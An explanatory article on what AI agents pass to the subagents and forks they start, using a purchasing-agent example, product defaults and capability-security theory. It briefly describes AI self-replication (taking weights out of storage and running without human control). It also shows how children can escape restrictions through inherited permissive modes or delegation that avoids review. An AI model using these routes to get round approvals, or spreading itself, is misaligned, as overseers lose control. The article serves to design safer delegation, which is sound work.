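# What AI agents pass on to the copies and subagents they create: credentials, budgets, contracts and obligations

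## What happens when an agent starts another agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by acting, looking at the result and acting again, with little or no human approval between the steps. Many agents can now start other agents to do part of the work. A new agent needs instructions, access to files and accounts, and perhaps money. The agent that starts it may also hold things that nobody thought about passing on, such as a trade secret or a half-finished deal with another company. What the new agent receives depends partly on settings that engineers chose in advance and partly on what the first agent happens to write in its message to the second.

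*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. The language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as a web search or a database query, and feeds the outcome back to the model as more text. The accumulated text is the agent's context. An agent's instructions and its record of what it has done and agreed to are therefore mostly text, while its powers lie outside the text, in the accounts and machines that the harness can reach. A second agent can be given either the text or the powers without the other.

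An agent starts another agent the same way it takes any other action. The model outputs a request that describes the job, and the harness starts a second loop with its own context. Both loops can use the same model, so nobody has to train or install anything.

Programmers already do this routinely. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) points out that users of the coding products Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, can switch on such helpers with one sentence. The sentence used in the paper's main comparison let the first agent decide how many helpers to start and how to divide the work. On randomly drawn programming tasks, the helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of one agent working alone. That gain is not worth the cost on most tasks, but the products still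 offer the option. According to Anthropic's manual for the feature, *Create custom subagents*, the agent in Claude Code can by default start helpers without being asked, and those helpers can start others.

Outside programming, few organisations deliberately connect their agents to one another, according to Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, banks and startups in mid-2026. The purchasing department in the example below is therefore somewhat ahead of common practice.

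### Four events that are easy to confuse

When one agent starts another, the first is the parent and the second is the child. A child that does part of its parent's task is a subagent.

The parent usually starts a fresh subagent. In Codex, as Lyu and colleagues describe it, the parent sends the child a message about its job, the child works on the same files but keeps its own conversation, and it reports back when it finishes. A fresh child in Claude Code also starts without the parent's conversation or the contents of the files the parent has read. It may load some standing instructions for the project, but it depends on the parent's message for everything else. If the message omits something the child needs, the child has to find it out or work without it.

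A fork is a subagent that begins as a copy of its parent, with the parent's conversation, instructions and tools. Anthropic recommends one when a fresh subagent would need too much background to be useful, or when a user wants to try several approaches from the same starting point. The fork receives the full conversation instead of a summary, so no details are lost, but it also receives everything irrelevant to its job. After the copy is made, parent and fork each add their own steps to their own conversations, and in Claude Code the parent sees only the fork's final result.

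An agent can also hand work to an existing agent instead of creating a new one. OpenAI's developer interface for multi-agent work has one command that creates a subagent and gives it a first task, and another that gives more work to an existing subagent. An existing agent brings its own history to the new job. It may also belong to a different department or company, with its own accounts and instructions, in which case the first agent need not pass on any access, though it still passes on information. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which one agent routes a query to a specialist agent, along with the whole original context.

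In self-replication, an AI system starts another copy of itself on a machine it can reach. The copy includes the agent program or the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built tests for this ability at the UK's AI Security Institute, split it into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of where they are stored, installing them on other hardware, and continuing to run there for a long time. An ordinary subagent requires none of this, because the service that runs the parent also runs the child and can stop both. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic use the term "autonomous replication" for a model that deploys and spreads itself without human control. They think small models may be months away from doing so on cheap household devices.

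The word "copy" thus has two meanings. A fork copies a conversation, whereas self-replication copies the machinery that runs conversations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls any agent that another agent creates a "replicant", whether it is a copy of its creator or a helper with a different function. The single term suits the paper's purpose of tracing every such agent to one responsible person. It is less useful for describing what a child agent receives, because a fork starts with its parent's whole conversation, while a fresh helper may start with a single paragraph.

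### A purchasing agent and its three children

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. The agent can read and write the company's order database and is allowed to spend up to $10,000. It has agreed to buy 500 parts from Supplier A, and it must keep A's prices secret. It then starts three subagents: a price researcher to find out what other suppliers charge, a negotiator to write to suppliers about terms, and a buyer to place orders.

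The manufacturer is the principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and whose instructions it should follow. The agent gets into the order database with a credential, which is data that proves a right to act, such as a password, a key (a long string of characters that a program sends with each request) or a digitally signed token. The $10,000 is a budget, a limit on how much of a resource the agent may use. Budgets can also limit computing time, the number of actions or the number of tokens, which here means the fragments of text that providers count to measure a model's work.

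The agent's last two items are obligations, which are things that an agent or its principal must do or refrain from doing. One is to buy the 500 parts, and the other is not to reveal the prices. An obligation is also owed to someone, who may be the principal who gave an instruction or a third party with a deal, such as Supplier A.

The purchasing agent and its three children form a spawn tree, which is a first agent and all its descendants. If the negotiator starts a translator to write to a supplier in Osaka, the tree gains a layer. The delegation chain is one path through that tree, with the principal at the top. Here, the manufacturer gave authority to the purchasing agent, which gave some to the negotiator, which gave some to the translator. If the translator offers the supplier a price, whether it has the authority to do so depends on every link in the chain, and the supplier can't see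 any of them.

The first question, before anyone divides up the items, is whether the purchasing agent had permission to start another agent. According to Blycha and colleagues, a human agent at common law may not delegate authority unless the principal has expressly or implicitly agreed, except for purely ministerial acts, which require no judgment. The rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. It does not govern the purchasing agent, because an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. But Blycha and colleagues argue that the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly to software, which can create helpers at machine speed and in numbers that no principal could review. The manufacturer that chose the purchasing agent, for example, may never have considered whether it also wanted a negotiator.

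### Why "inheritance" is several questions

Engineers tend to say that a child agent "inherits" things from its parent. In Anthropic's manual, the word covers the parent's conversation, permission rules and choice of model. The metaphor is misleading in one respect, because a parent agent usually keeps working, whereas the previous owner of an inherited house is gone. The parent could therefore keep an item and give the child a copy, hand it over and do without it, share it, or pass on nothing. Which of these is possible depends on the kind of item.

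An agent can share a credential without losing any of its own access. If the purchasing agent gives its database key to all three children, four agents hold a working key. But any of the four can now misuse or leak it, and if they all send the same string, the database cannot distinguish the buyer from the price researcher.

Giving a child agent the same powers as its parent can cause problems even without misuse. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which subagents at first had the same tools as the main agent. Conflicts arose when both tried to update the same to-do list at once, so the developers took the list-editing tools away from the subagents. Two agents that write to one order database could conflict in the same way over purchase orders. The manufacturer therefore has to decide which child agents need to write to the database, which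 need only to read it and which need neither. Reid and colleagues hold that a child should generally get a subset of its parent's permissions, which security engineers call attenuation, but that leaves open which subset and who enforces it.

A budget behaves in the opposite way, because spending uses it up. Forking an agent copies the sentence that states the budget but doesn't add any money. If the parent's conversation contains the instruction "you may spend $10,000" and the parent forks three times, four agents now have that instruction. If each counts only its own purchases, they could spend $40,000 in total without any of them exceeding its limit. The possible overspending grows with each layer of agents. If agents start three children each until there are three layers below the first, there are 40 agents (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), and the same instruction would let them spend $400,000.

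Computing also costs money, even if no one buys parts. Lyu and colleagues gave an agent and its subagents a time budget of up to 20 hours and kept them working past the point where they would have stopped on their own. With one of the models, such a run cost about $500 on average. A run that ended at its natural stopping point cost under $20. Someone at the manufacturer therefore has to decide how much each child may spend, who tracks the total, what happens to unspent money, and whether the bill for Supplier A's 500 parts comes out of the same $10,000.

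Unlike a permission, which is useful once any agent in the tree has it, a prohibition works only if it reaches every agent that can break it. Suppose the parent starts a fresh negotiator and gives it Supplier A's price to beat, but doesn't say that the price is secret. The child doesn't know about the ban, and the obvious way to press Supplier B for a discount is to quote A's price.

A fork would have both A's prices and the ban on disclosing them. A price researcher that never received the prices could not leak them from its own context, and would hardly need the ban unless it could look the prices up in the order database. A milder version of this problem already occurs in coding products. Certain Claude Code subagents start without the project's instruction files, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach them, such as an instruction to ignore a particular folder.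 The two questions here are which children should have A's prices and how to pass the duty of secrecy to those that do.

The promise to buy 500 parts remains a single obligation when the agent that made it is copied. Supplier A still expects to sell 500 parts, and probably doesn't know that any copying took place. But each copy has its own record of the deal, and agents act on their records. If the parent and three forks each find the unfinished purchase in their context and complete it, A receives orders for 2,000 parts. If each assumes that another will complete it, A receives no order at all.

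A duty to act, such as placing the order, needs only one agent to perform it once, whereas every agent that has the prices must keep them secret. Somebody has to decide which child, if any, takes over the purchase and how the others find out that it has gone through. It is also unclear whether the negotiator may renegotiate terms that its parent accepted, and who is responsible for Supplier A's order if the parent shuts down before the buyer has placed it.

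## What current agent products pass on by default

If a manufacturer configures nothing, the defaults in its agent software determine the answers to most of these questions. These defaults differ between products and change within months, so any claim about them needs a date.

Claude Code and Codex are coding tools that work on a user's own files. Anthropic's Agent SDK gives other developers the tools that Claude Code is built on. Other companies' programs call OpenAI's models through its Responses API, which has a multi-agent mode in beta. OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own computers and message through chat services such as Telegram and Discord.

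In these products, a child agent may inherit its parent's tools, which are the actions the harness will carry out when the model calls them, and its permission mode, which determines which of those actions go ahead without a person's approval. It may also inherit the parent's conversation, the project instructions that a team keeps in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the approvals that a person has already given.

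| Product and date of documentation | Tools | Permission mode | Conversation | Project instructions | Approvals |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, fresh subagent (November 2026) | Every tool available to subagents, unless its file lists fewer | A permissive or planning parent imposes its mode; otherwise the child's own setting counts | None, only a task message | Yes, except for certain types | Requests go to the user; a lasting yes covers the whole session |
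| Claude Code, fork (November 2026) | Exactly the parent's | The parent's | All of it | Copied with the conversation | As for a fresh subagent |
| Codex (June 2026) | The parent's tool servers, unless its file sets others | The parent's sandbox; live changes override the child's file | The child keeps its own | The child's file adds its own instructions | Requests go to the user; in unattended runs they fail |
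| Responses API (November 2026) | Every tool in the request | No modes | As much as the parent chooses | OpenAI adds fixed team instructions | Up to the developer's program |
| OpenClaw (July to October 2026) | The parent's or target agent's, minus a fixed list | A sandboxed parent cannot start an unsandboxed child | None, except on request or in chat threads | Two files only | The child keeps the tool policy it started with |

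### Tools

A Claude Code user can define a type of subagent in a short text file. The file needs a name and a description, and everything else is optional, including the list of tools. If the user omits the list, the subagent gets every tool that Claude Code makes available to subagents, according to Anthropic's manual of November 2026. The built-in general-purpose subagent, which the parent agent can start without such a file, gets the same tools.

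That set is slightly smaller than the parent's. Claude Code withholds a few tools from every fresh subagent, such as the one for asking the user a question, and withholds more from subagents that run in the background while the parent carries on, as most do. Subagents can still read and edit files, run shell commands and fetch web pages. They also get every tool from the parent's tool servers, which are programs that connect an agent to an outside service such as a database. The purchasing agent would probably reach the order database through a tool server, so by default the price researcher would get the same tools for writing to the database, although it needs at most to read it.

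Users can shorten the list of tools, but a tool's name is only a rough guide to what a child can do with it. Anthropic describes one of its sample subagents, a code reviewer, as read-only. The reviewer lacks the tools for editing and writing files but keeps the shell, and a shell command can change a file. Anthropic limits the shell of another sample, a database reader, with a script that blocks any command containing words such as INSERT or DELETE. Without such a script, it's hard to restrict individual commands for one child alone. If a user tries to deny only `git push`, the command that uploads code, in the child's file, the child loses its whole shell. To ban just that command, the user has to put a rule in the session's settings, and that rule also applies to the parent.

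A child can also get tools its parent lacks, because its file can name a tool server that the main conversation never connects to. Claude Code connects the server when the child starts and disconnects it when the child finishes, so the tool descriptions stay out of the parent's context. Suppose the manufacturer gives a payment server to the buyer but not to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent can't pay anyone directly, but it writes the buyer's task and can tell the buyer to pay. Withholding the server from the parent therefore saves context but does little to limit what the parent can get done. Anthropic's safeguard depends on the file's origin, and since version 2.1.238 Claude Code has loaded such a server from a project's files only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

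Subagents that start their own subagents raise a similar problem. A user can restrict which types of subagent the main agent may start, but Claude Code ignores the same restriction in a subagent's file. Anthropic advises users not to give the tool for starting agents to any reviewer subagent that should stay read-only, presumably because the reviewer could otherwise start a general-purpose subagent with write access.

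The Responses API offers less choice. According to OpenAI's documentation of November 2026, every agent in the tree runs on the same model and can use every tool the developer configured in the request. If the manufacturer's request includes a function for placing orders, the price researcher can call it. OpenAI also adds instructions, which the developer can't remove, telling each agent that the others are "equally intelligent and capable" and have the same tools.

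The manufacturer can intervene at one point, because its own program has to run the functions it defined. Each call includes the name of the agent that made it, so the program could refuse an order from any agent but the buyer. OpenAI's sample code doesn't check which agent made a call and runs them all the same way. Calls to tools that run on OpenAI's servers, such as web search, don't go through the developer's program.

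Under OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* of October 2026, a subagent starts with the tool policy of its parent, or of the separately configured agent it runs as. OpenClaw then removes a fixed list of tools, including those for scheduling jobs, administering the server and sending messages to other sessions. Ordinary settings can't restore these tools, but an operator can remove more.

OpenClaw also normally applies a caller's tool limits to its child, with one deliberate exception. An operator can let a front-desk agent that may not run commands or edit files hand work to a named coding agent that may. The front-desk agent can't give itself this exception, because it exists only in the operator's configuration, and the coding agent can't pass it on to a third agent. Claude Code's extra tool servers have a similar effect, but in OpenClaw the operator has to name both the delegating agent and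 the receiving agent.

### A fresh subagent and a fork

A fresh subagent in Claude Code starts with the parent's task message, its own system prompt (the standing text that defines its role), the project's instruction files and usually a snapshot of the state of the code, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* (November 2026). A user can switch off the project files for a particular type of subagent, but the rules set by an organisation's administrators normally still load. The subagent does not receive the parent's system prompt or saved memory.

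A fork gets its parent's conversation, model and exact set of tools, without the filters that limit a fresh subagent's tools. A user can write a short tool list for a fresh price researcher, but a fork has no file of its own to hold one, so a researcher that needs the whole conversation also gets all the parent's tools. Claude Code can give a fork a separate copy of the project's files to edit, which protects the originals but not an order database.

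Forks have also become more common without users having to do anything. From version 2.1.302, Claude can start a fork by default in an application built on the Agent SDK, and a developer who doesn't want this has to add a rule against it. A company may have given its agents a new way to copy their entire conversation and tools just by updating its software.

When a parent model starts a child in the Responses API, it sets a parameter to choose how much of the conversation to pass on. The developer's log shows this setting, but the message to the child is encrypted. The manufacturer could therefore see that the negotiator had received the whole conversation, but not read the purchasing agent's instructions to it.

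According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* of September 2026, a child starts fresh unless the parent asks for a fork, which gives the child a copy of the parent's conversation. In chat threads, a fork is the default. OpenClaw recommends using forks only "sparingly". If the conversation is too long to copy, the child starts fresh and OpenClaw reports this to the parent. As of July, according to OpenClaw, a fresh child received only two instruction files, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, and not the files that describe the assistant's personality, its user or its memories.

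However, a child that starts fresh may still be able to look up what it wasn't told. By October, most OpenClaw children had tools for listing other sessions and reading their history, which they had lacked by default in July. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration* (September 2026), these tools by default reach every session on the server, including other users' transcripts. A price researcher that started fresh could therefore open the purchasing agent's conversation and read Supplier A's prices. A sandboxed child could not, because by default it can see only sessions that it started itself. In July the history tool also blanked out text that looked like a credential, but the October documentation describes it as working "without secret masking", so a child with access to the parent's chat could also read any key pasted there.

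Stored credentials can also reach a child that receives none of its parent's conversation. As OpenClaw described it in September, an OpenClaw child uses the credentials of the agent it runs as and falls back on a shared store if those are missing. OpenClaw's *auth credential semantics* (May 2026) adds that an agent without its own credentials reads the shared ones when it needs them instead of copying them. This leaves fewer copies of a key that could leak, but the child can still use the key. As of July, OpenClaw did not yet support fully separate credentials for each agent.

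### Permission modes and sandboxes

In manual mode, Claude Code prompts a person before any action that needs approval. Three other modes prompt less often. One accepts file edits automatically, another uses a second model to evaluate the agent's actions, and the most permissive skips nearly all checks. In planning mode, the agent explores and proposes changes without making them.

A user can set a permission mode in a subagent's file, but if the parent is in any of the three permissive modes, Claude Code ignores that setting and runs the subagent in the parent's mode. For example, if a user sets the price researcher to ask before each edit and later lets the main session edit freely, the researcher can edit freely too.

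This means that in the mode that accepts edits, the "read-only" sample code reviewer could delete a file without asking anyone. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in that mode also approves common file commands in the working folder, including `rm`, which deletes files, and `sed`, which can rewrite them. When a parent skips checks altogether, Anthropic warns, its children inherit full access to the system and may have "less constrained behavior" than the main agent. In every mode, a few dangerous actions still need a person's approval, and both rules that forbid a tool and the child's own tool list still apply. A user who works in a permissive mode should therefore restrict a child through its tool list rather than its mode.

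When the parent is in manual mode, by contrast, the mode set in the child's file applies, even if it is looser than the parent's. A child can then accept its own edits while its parent has to ask about each one. Since version 2.1.267, however, the child can't use the mode that skips nearly all checks.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed only the three permissive modes as modes a child agent could not leave. By November, Anthropic had added planning mode to the list, so that an agent can't avoid having its plan reviewed by giving the work to a child.

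OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026) describes two separate controls in Codex. The operating system enforces a sandbox around the agent's commands, and an approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask. By default, commands can write only in the current working folder and temporary folders, and can't use the network. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* (June 2026), a child gets its parent's current sandbox policy. A user can set a tighter policy, such as read-only, in the child's file.

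But when Codex starts a child, it reapplies any settings the user has changed during the session, even if they conflict with the child's configuration file. One such setting, nicknamed "yolo", removes both the sandbox and the approvals. With it on, a child can write anywhere, even if its file marks it as read-only. If the user instead switches the session to read-only, any child started afterwards should also be read-only, even if its file allows writing.

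Docker made a similar choice in its agent framework. As of August 2026, a new session can take its safety mode from the agent's configuration, but a child that receives delegated work takes the mode of the running session. OpenClaw does not let a sandboxed parent start a child outside a sandbox, though a parent without a sandbox can still require one for its child.

### Approvals

When a background child in Claude Code needs permission for something, the request appears in the main session with the child's name on it. The user can allow that single action or give an answer that lasts, for instance until the session ends. A lasting answer applies to the whole session, including the parent. If the negotiator asks to use the email tool and the user allows it for the rest of the session, the purchasing agent can then send email without asking, and so can any other child that has the tool, even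 though the request named only the negotiator.

Starting a child agent needs no approval. Anthropic lists the tool for starting agents among those that run without a permission prompt, even in a mode that refuses every action that would otherwise need one. So the manufacturer that never considered whether it wanted a negotiator won't be prompted to decide.

Codex differs from Claude Code on this point, though Willison (2026) wrote in March that their subagents were very similar. As of June, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. It also showed the user which agent an approval request came from. If nobody was there to answer, the action failed and the parent agent received the error.

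OpenClaw records a child's tool policy when the child starts. If an operator later loosens a policy that was too strict, the existing child keeps the old one, so the operator has to start a new child.

### The case for inheritance

Anthropic and OpenAI both advise users to give children less than these defaults do. Anthropic tells users to grant "only necessary permissions", and OpenAI recommends narrow agents with tools that match one clear job. This advice agrees with Reid and colleagues' general rule that a child should get a subset of its parent's permissions. But it mainly helps people who write a file for each type of subagent. Someone who never writes one gets a general-purpose child with the full set of tools, or a fork that inherits everything.

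There are still good reasons for generous defaults. If a user let the purchasing agent work freely but its three children each started in manual mode, the user would have to answer the same questions several times. People who answer many such questions probably stop reading them. In an unattended run, nobody answers and the children's work fails. A default list of tools can't suit every job either, because the software can't determine in advance which tools a child will need, and a child that lacks one may fail or hand the work back.

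Sharing the conversation has a similar advantage, because the parent doesn't have to guess what the child will need. It can also be cheaper. A model provider can cache the result of processing text and reuse it when a later request begins with exactly the same text. A fork begins with the same system prompt, tool definitions and messages as its parent, so its first request can reuse the parent's cached work. Anthropic therefore describes a fork as cheaper when a child needs what is already in its parent's conversation. OpenClaw says that fresh children use fewer tokens. Both can be true, because a fresh child is cheap only if it can do its job without rereading what its parent has read.

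A harness can restrict a fork's tools and keep the saving from the cache by leaving a forbidden tool on the list and refusing to run it. Removing the tool would change the text at the start of the request, so the cache could not be reused. Claude Code already takes this approach with a fork at the maximum nesting depth, which still has the tool for starting agents on its list but gets an error if it uses it. When a parent resumes after its children have finished, OpenClaw similarly keeps the tool definitions as they were and reports a forbidden tool as unavailable. Claude Code could use the same method to refuse a forked price researcher's attempts to write to the order database.

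Inheritance is hardest to justify when a parent's permissive mode overrides a stricter setting in the child's file. The user who wrote that setting decided that this child should ask first, and the override cancels that decision in order to reduce the number of prompts. A better default would use the stricter of the two settings. Planning mode would still apply to every child, and children would still inherit any restrictions the user had added to the session. Some unattended runs that now succeed would fail, but only when they used children that somebody had deliberately restricted, and the error would show the user which restriction to reconsider.

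## Capability-based security: giving a child only what it needs

The question of what a parent passes on to its children came up in operating systems decades before it did with AI agents, because running programs also start other programs. Some systems give a new program everything its parent has, and someone then has to remove what it doesn't need. In others, the new program starts with nothing, and the parent gives it each thing it needs.

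### A child that starts with everything

Unix, whose design Linux follows, takes the first approach. A running program, called a process, starts another by calling the function fork, which duplicates the process. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page, the child gets the same memory contents as its parent and copies of the parent's file descriptors, the numbers by which a process refers to files it has opened. The child also inherits copies of the parent's user and group IDs, according to the manual's *credentials(7)* page. Linux checks these IDs when a process tries to open a file, so a child of Alice's process can open all of Alice's files, including ones its parent never opened.

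*A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019) traces this design to convenience. Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, thought it existed mainly because it was easy to add, and the first version took 27 lines of assembly code. Copying also spares the programmer a lot of decisions. Fork needs no arguments, whereas the Windows function for starting a process takes ten parameters and many optional flags. A Unix programmer can still restrict a child by having it give up rights before it loads a new program.

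The programmer has to remember everything the child should lose. Baumann and colleagues give the examples of closing files, erasing secrets from memory and cutting the child off from other parts of the system. They argue that fork therefore violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the rights its job requires. If the programmer forgets something, the child keeps a right it doesn't need, and probably nobody notices because everything still works.

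A forked agent has the same weakness, and its secrets are harder to erase. To remove Supplier A's prices from a forked negotiator's context, the harness would have to find and delete every passage in the copied conversation that states or implies them.

### A child that starts with nothing

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. Capability systems date from the 1960s. In a pure capability system, a new program has no user identity to draw permissions from and can use only the resources for which it holds a capability. If the parent does not pass on a capability the child needs, the child's attempt to use that resource fails, and the error shows what was missing.

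*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains how rights move in the object-capability version, where capabilities are references between pieces of software. Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she has a capability to Carol and another to Bob, since messages can travel only along capabilities. No transfer can therefore connect two objects that had no path between them before. The manufacturer could check whether the price researcher can ever reach the payment system by looking for a chain of references from one to the other, without having to predict what the researcher might try.

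Many systems instead attach an access control list to each resource, naming the users who may use it. Miller and colleagues point out that such a list is hard to maintain when the users keep changing. In practice, it therefore names broad accounts and gives every program under an account the same access. This works much better for a company with a stable staff than for a spawn tree that grows to 40 agents and disappears within an hour. Nobody will add 40 entries to the order database's list, so the children will probably run under their parent's account.

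People share their credentials when delegation is inconvenient. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, gives the example of Bob, who may read a file and wants Carol to read it too. Bob has to ask Alice, who controls the access list. If she isn't available, he could wait, but he is more likely to give Carol his login. A purchasing agent does the same thing when it pastes its database key into a child's instructions.

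### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates a deeper problem with access lists through a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for the company on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.

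That directory also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX. It did, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

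The user never had the right to write to BILL and supplied only its name. The compiler had that right but was supposed to use it for statistics. The damage was possible because the name and the right came from different parties, and the compiler's request did not specify which of its rights it was using. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and couldn't keep their authority separate.

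The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse any output file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there, and the programmers wrote that part of the code before the name SYSX existed. It could refuse BILL in particular, but then somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained at least fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

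In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability to STAT, and the user would pass the compiler a capability to the output file instead of a name. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL would have no capability to that file to pass. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides named after Hardy's paper, describes a version for ordinary Unix in which a separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file descriptor. Descriptors behave like capabilities here because a process can't get access to a new file by guessing a number.

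The manufacturer's agents could repeat Tymshare's accident. Suppose the buyer may write to the order database but the price researcher may not. The researcher asks the buyer to save its price comparison in record 812, and the buyer does so using its own write permission. If record 812 holds Supplier A's order, the comparison overwrites it. A wrong digit in the record number is enough to cause this, even without an attacker. Under a capability scheme, the researcher would have to send the buyer a reference to a record that the researcher itself may write to, and the researcher has no such reference for record 812.

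For this to work with language models, the harness has to hold the references itself. It could show the buyer a label such as "record 1", look the label up in a list it keeps for that buyer alone, and reject any label that isn't there. If the harness instead gives the model a secret string that works for anyone who presents it, the model can copy the string into a message, and anyone who reads the message can use it.

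Some of the deputy's confusion can return, depending on the format of the capabilities. Karp (2026), in *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities*, describes what he concedes is a corner case, in which a caller has one certificate for querying a resource and another for updating it. The caller wants to use the query right for the first item in a request and the update right for the second, but cannot specify this because the two rights share one name.

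### A formal definition of passing on less

The general rule for passing on rights is attenuation, and it has an exact form. Let R(x) be the set of things that agent x may do. A parent attenuates when it creates a child for which

R(child) ⊆ R(parent).

The child may do only what its parent may do. Even a child that inherits all of its parent's permissions satisfies this condition.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, uses a stricter rule that fixes the child's rights instead of merely capping them:

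R(child) = R(parent) ∩ R(role).

Here, a role is a set of rights suited to a type of job. Suppose the buyer role allows reading open orders and approving invoices. If the purchasing agent can read every order but can't approve invoices, the buyer it creates can only read open orders. Software outside the model computes this intersection of the role and the parent's rights, so the parent can't grant too much by mistake or because it was tricked. But somebody has to write the role, and if it is too broad, the child can still receive rights it doesn't need.

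Rights are only half of what passes down. In Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, a grant is a record that gives an agent authority for one task. It contains four sets of terms that matter here:

- C, the capabilities, which are effects the agent may cause, such as reading a file or spending up to $50.
- O, the obligations, which are facts that must hold before the agent may act, such as a manager's approval.
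- X, the constraints on which sources may settle details that the grant leaves open, such as a recipient's address.
- Δ, the conditions under which the grant is valid, such as a deadline or a limit on further delegation.

A child's grant, marked with a prime, is at or below its parent's if

C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′, and Δ′ implies Δ.

A child may do at most what its parent may do, and must satisfy at least the conditions its parent must satisfy. Wei and Xiong's rule is therefore that delegation may only intersect capabilities and add obligations, constraints and conditions. If delegation could remove these requirements, an agent could get around any restriction by starting a child. For example, a purchasing agent that needed a manager's approval for each order could start a child that didn't need it.

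In their example, an assistant is allowed to read a user's expense receipts and send a summary to the user's manager once the manager has approved it. The assistant asks another agent to review the summary. The reviewer's grant lets it read the summary and repeats the approval requirement, but does not let it send the summary to anyone.

In this model, an "obligation" is a condition that must hold before an agent acts, a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere in this discussion. Copying such a condition to every child is harmless. The promise to buy 500 parts is different, because only one agent should carry it out. The add-only rule therefore suits approvals and prohibitions, but somebody has to separately assign each duty to do something.

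### Why delegation cannot add rights

Wei and Xiong prove a theorem they call "Delegation cannot amplify". It assumes that every delegation follows the rule above, and that a checkpoint verifies the grant behind each action and tests the action against it. Under these assumptions, every grant in the tree is no broader than the one at the top, and no chain of delegations permits an effect outside the top grant's capabilities.

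The proof is by induction along the chain. With no delegations, the only grant is γ₀, which is at or below itself. Now assume that after n delegations the grant γₙ is at or below γ₀. The next delegation produces γₙ₊₁, which is at or below γₙ. A subset of a subset is a subset, so

Cₙ₊₁ ⊆ Cₙ ⊆ C₀.

The obligations grow in the other direction, O₀ ⊆ Oₙ ⊆ Oₙ₊₁, and the same reasoning covers the remaining terms, so γₙ₊₁ is also at or below γ₀. The checkpoint permits only effects in the capabilities of the grant presented to it, and these all lie within C₀, however long the chain is and however many agents there are.

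Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions:

- Every delegation actually narrows the grant or leaves it unchanged.
- Grants and delegation credentials arrive through a signed channel, and the checkpoint verifies them. Text in an agent's context never counts as a grant, even if it claims to be one.
- The credential carries the terms themselves and not just a name such as "orders", and the checkpoint can interpret them.
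- Every effect passes through a checkpoint, which refuses any call whose possible effects it doesn't know.
- Children that share a spending limit draw on one common record.
- Nobody has compromised the software that issues grants, keeps credentials or checks calls.

The theorem also covers only declared effects, because the checkpoint relies on a signed declaration of what each tool call can cause. If a supplier portal declares that it records a quote but also forwards the quote to a partner, the forwarding happens without permission. Wei and Xiong prove separately that actual effects stay within the grant if the declarations omit nothing, but they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee complete declarations for a third party's closed service.

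Current systems are far from meeting these conditions. In a 2026 measurement that Wei and Xiong cite, about 40% of 7,973 reachable remote tool servers exposed tools without authentication. Wei and Xiong have not measured a deployed version of their own model, so the theorem is better evidence of what engineers should build than of how safe current agents are. Muruaga built a related system and tested it on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all of them produced the expected result. These tests show only that the program follows its rules in cases its author anticipated.

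### The purchasing agent's children

In the manufacturer's case, the rule gives each child a short list of permissions. This example assumes that the purchasing agent, besides having access to the database and the $10,000, may read public web pages and email approved suppliers, because it can't pass on rights it doesn't have.

| Agent | Order database | Outside contact | Spending | Added conditions |
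| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Purchasing agent | Read and write everything | Public web pages; email to approved suppliers | Up to $10,000 | None |
| Price researcher | Read part numbers and quantities | Public web pages | None | May not start children |
| Negotiator | Read part specifications | Email to Suppliers B and C | None | May not accept terms; may start a translator |
| Buyer | Read Supplier A's order and update that one record | Send the order to Supplier A | Up to the agreed price of the 500 parts | A manager approves first; may not start children |

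The ban on disclosing A's prices applies to all four agents because every child inherits it under the add-only rule, but only the buyer can see the prices. The negotiator may need a figure to bargain against, and the manufacturer can give it a maximum price that doesn't come from A's quote. The researcher shouldn't have A's prices either, because requesting a web page sends text to whoever runs the site.

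If the negotiator starts a translator for the letter to Osaka, the translator needs only the text of that letter. It can return the translation for the negotiator to send, so it doesn't need access to the database or email.

These rights are narrower than most tool lists can express. Permission to use email covers a message to a newspaper as well as one to Supplier B, so Wei and Xiong define rights by their effects, including who receives what. If the email service can't reliably report the recipient to the checkpoint, their model blocks the call instead of allowing all email.

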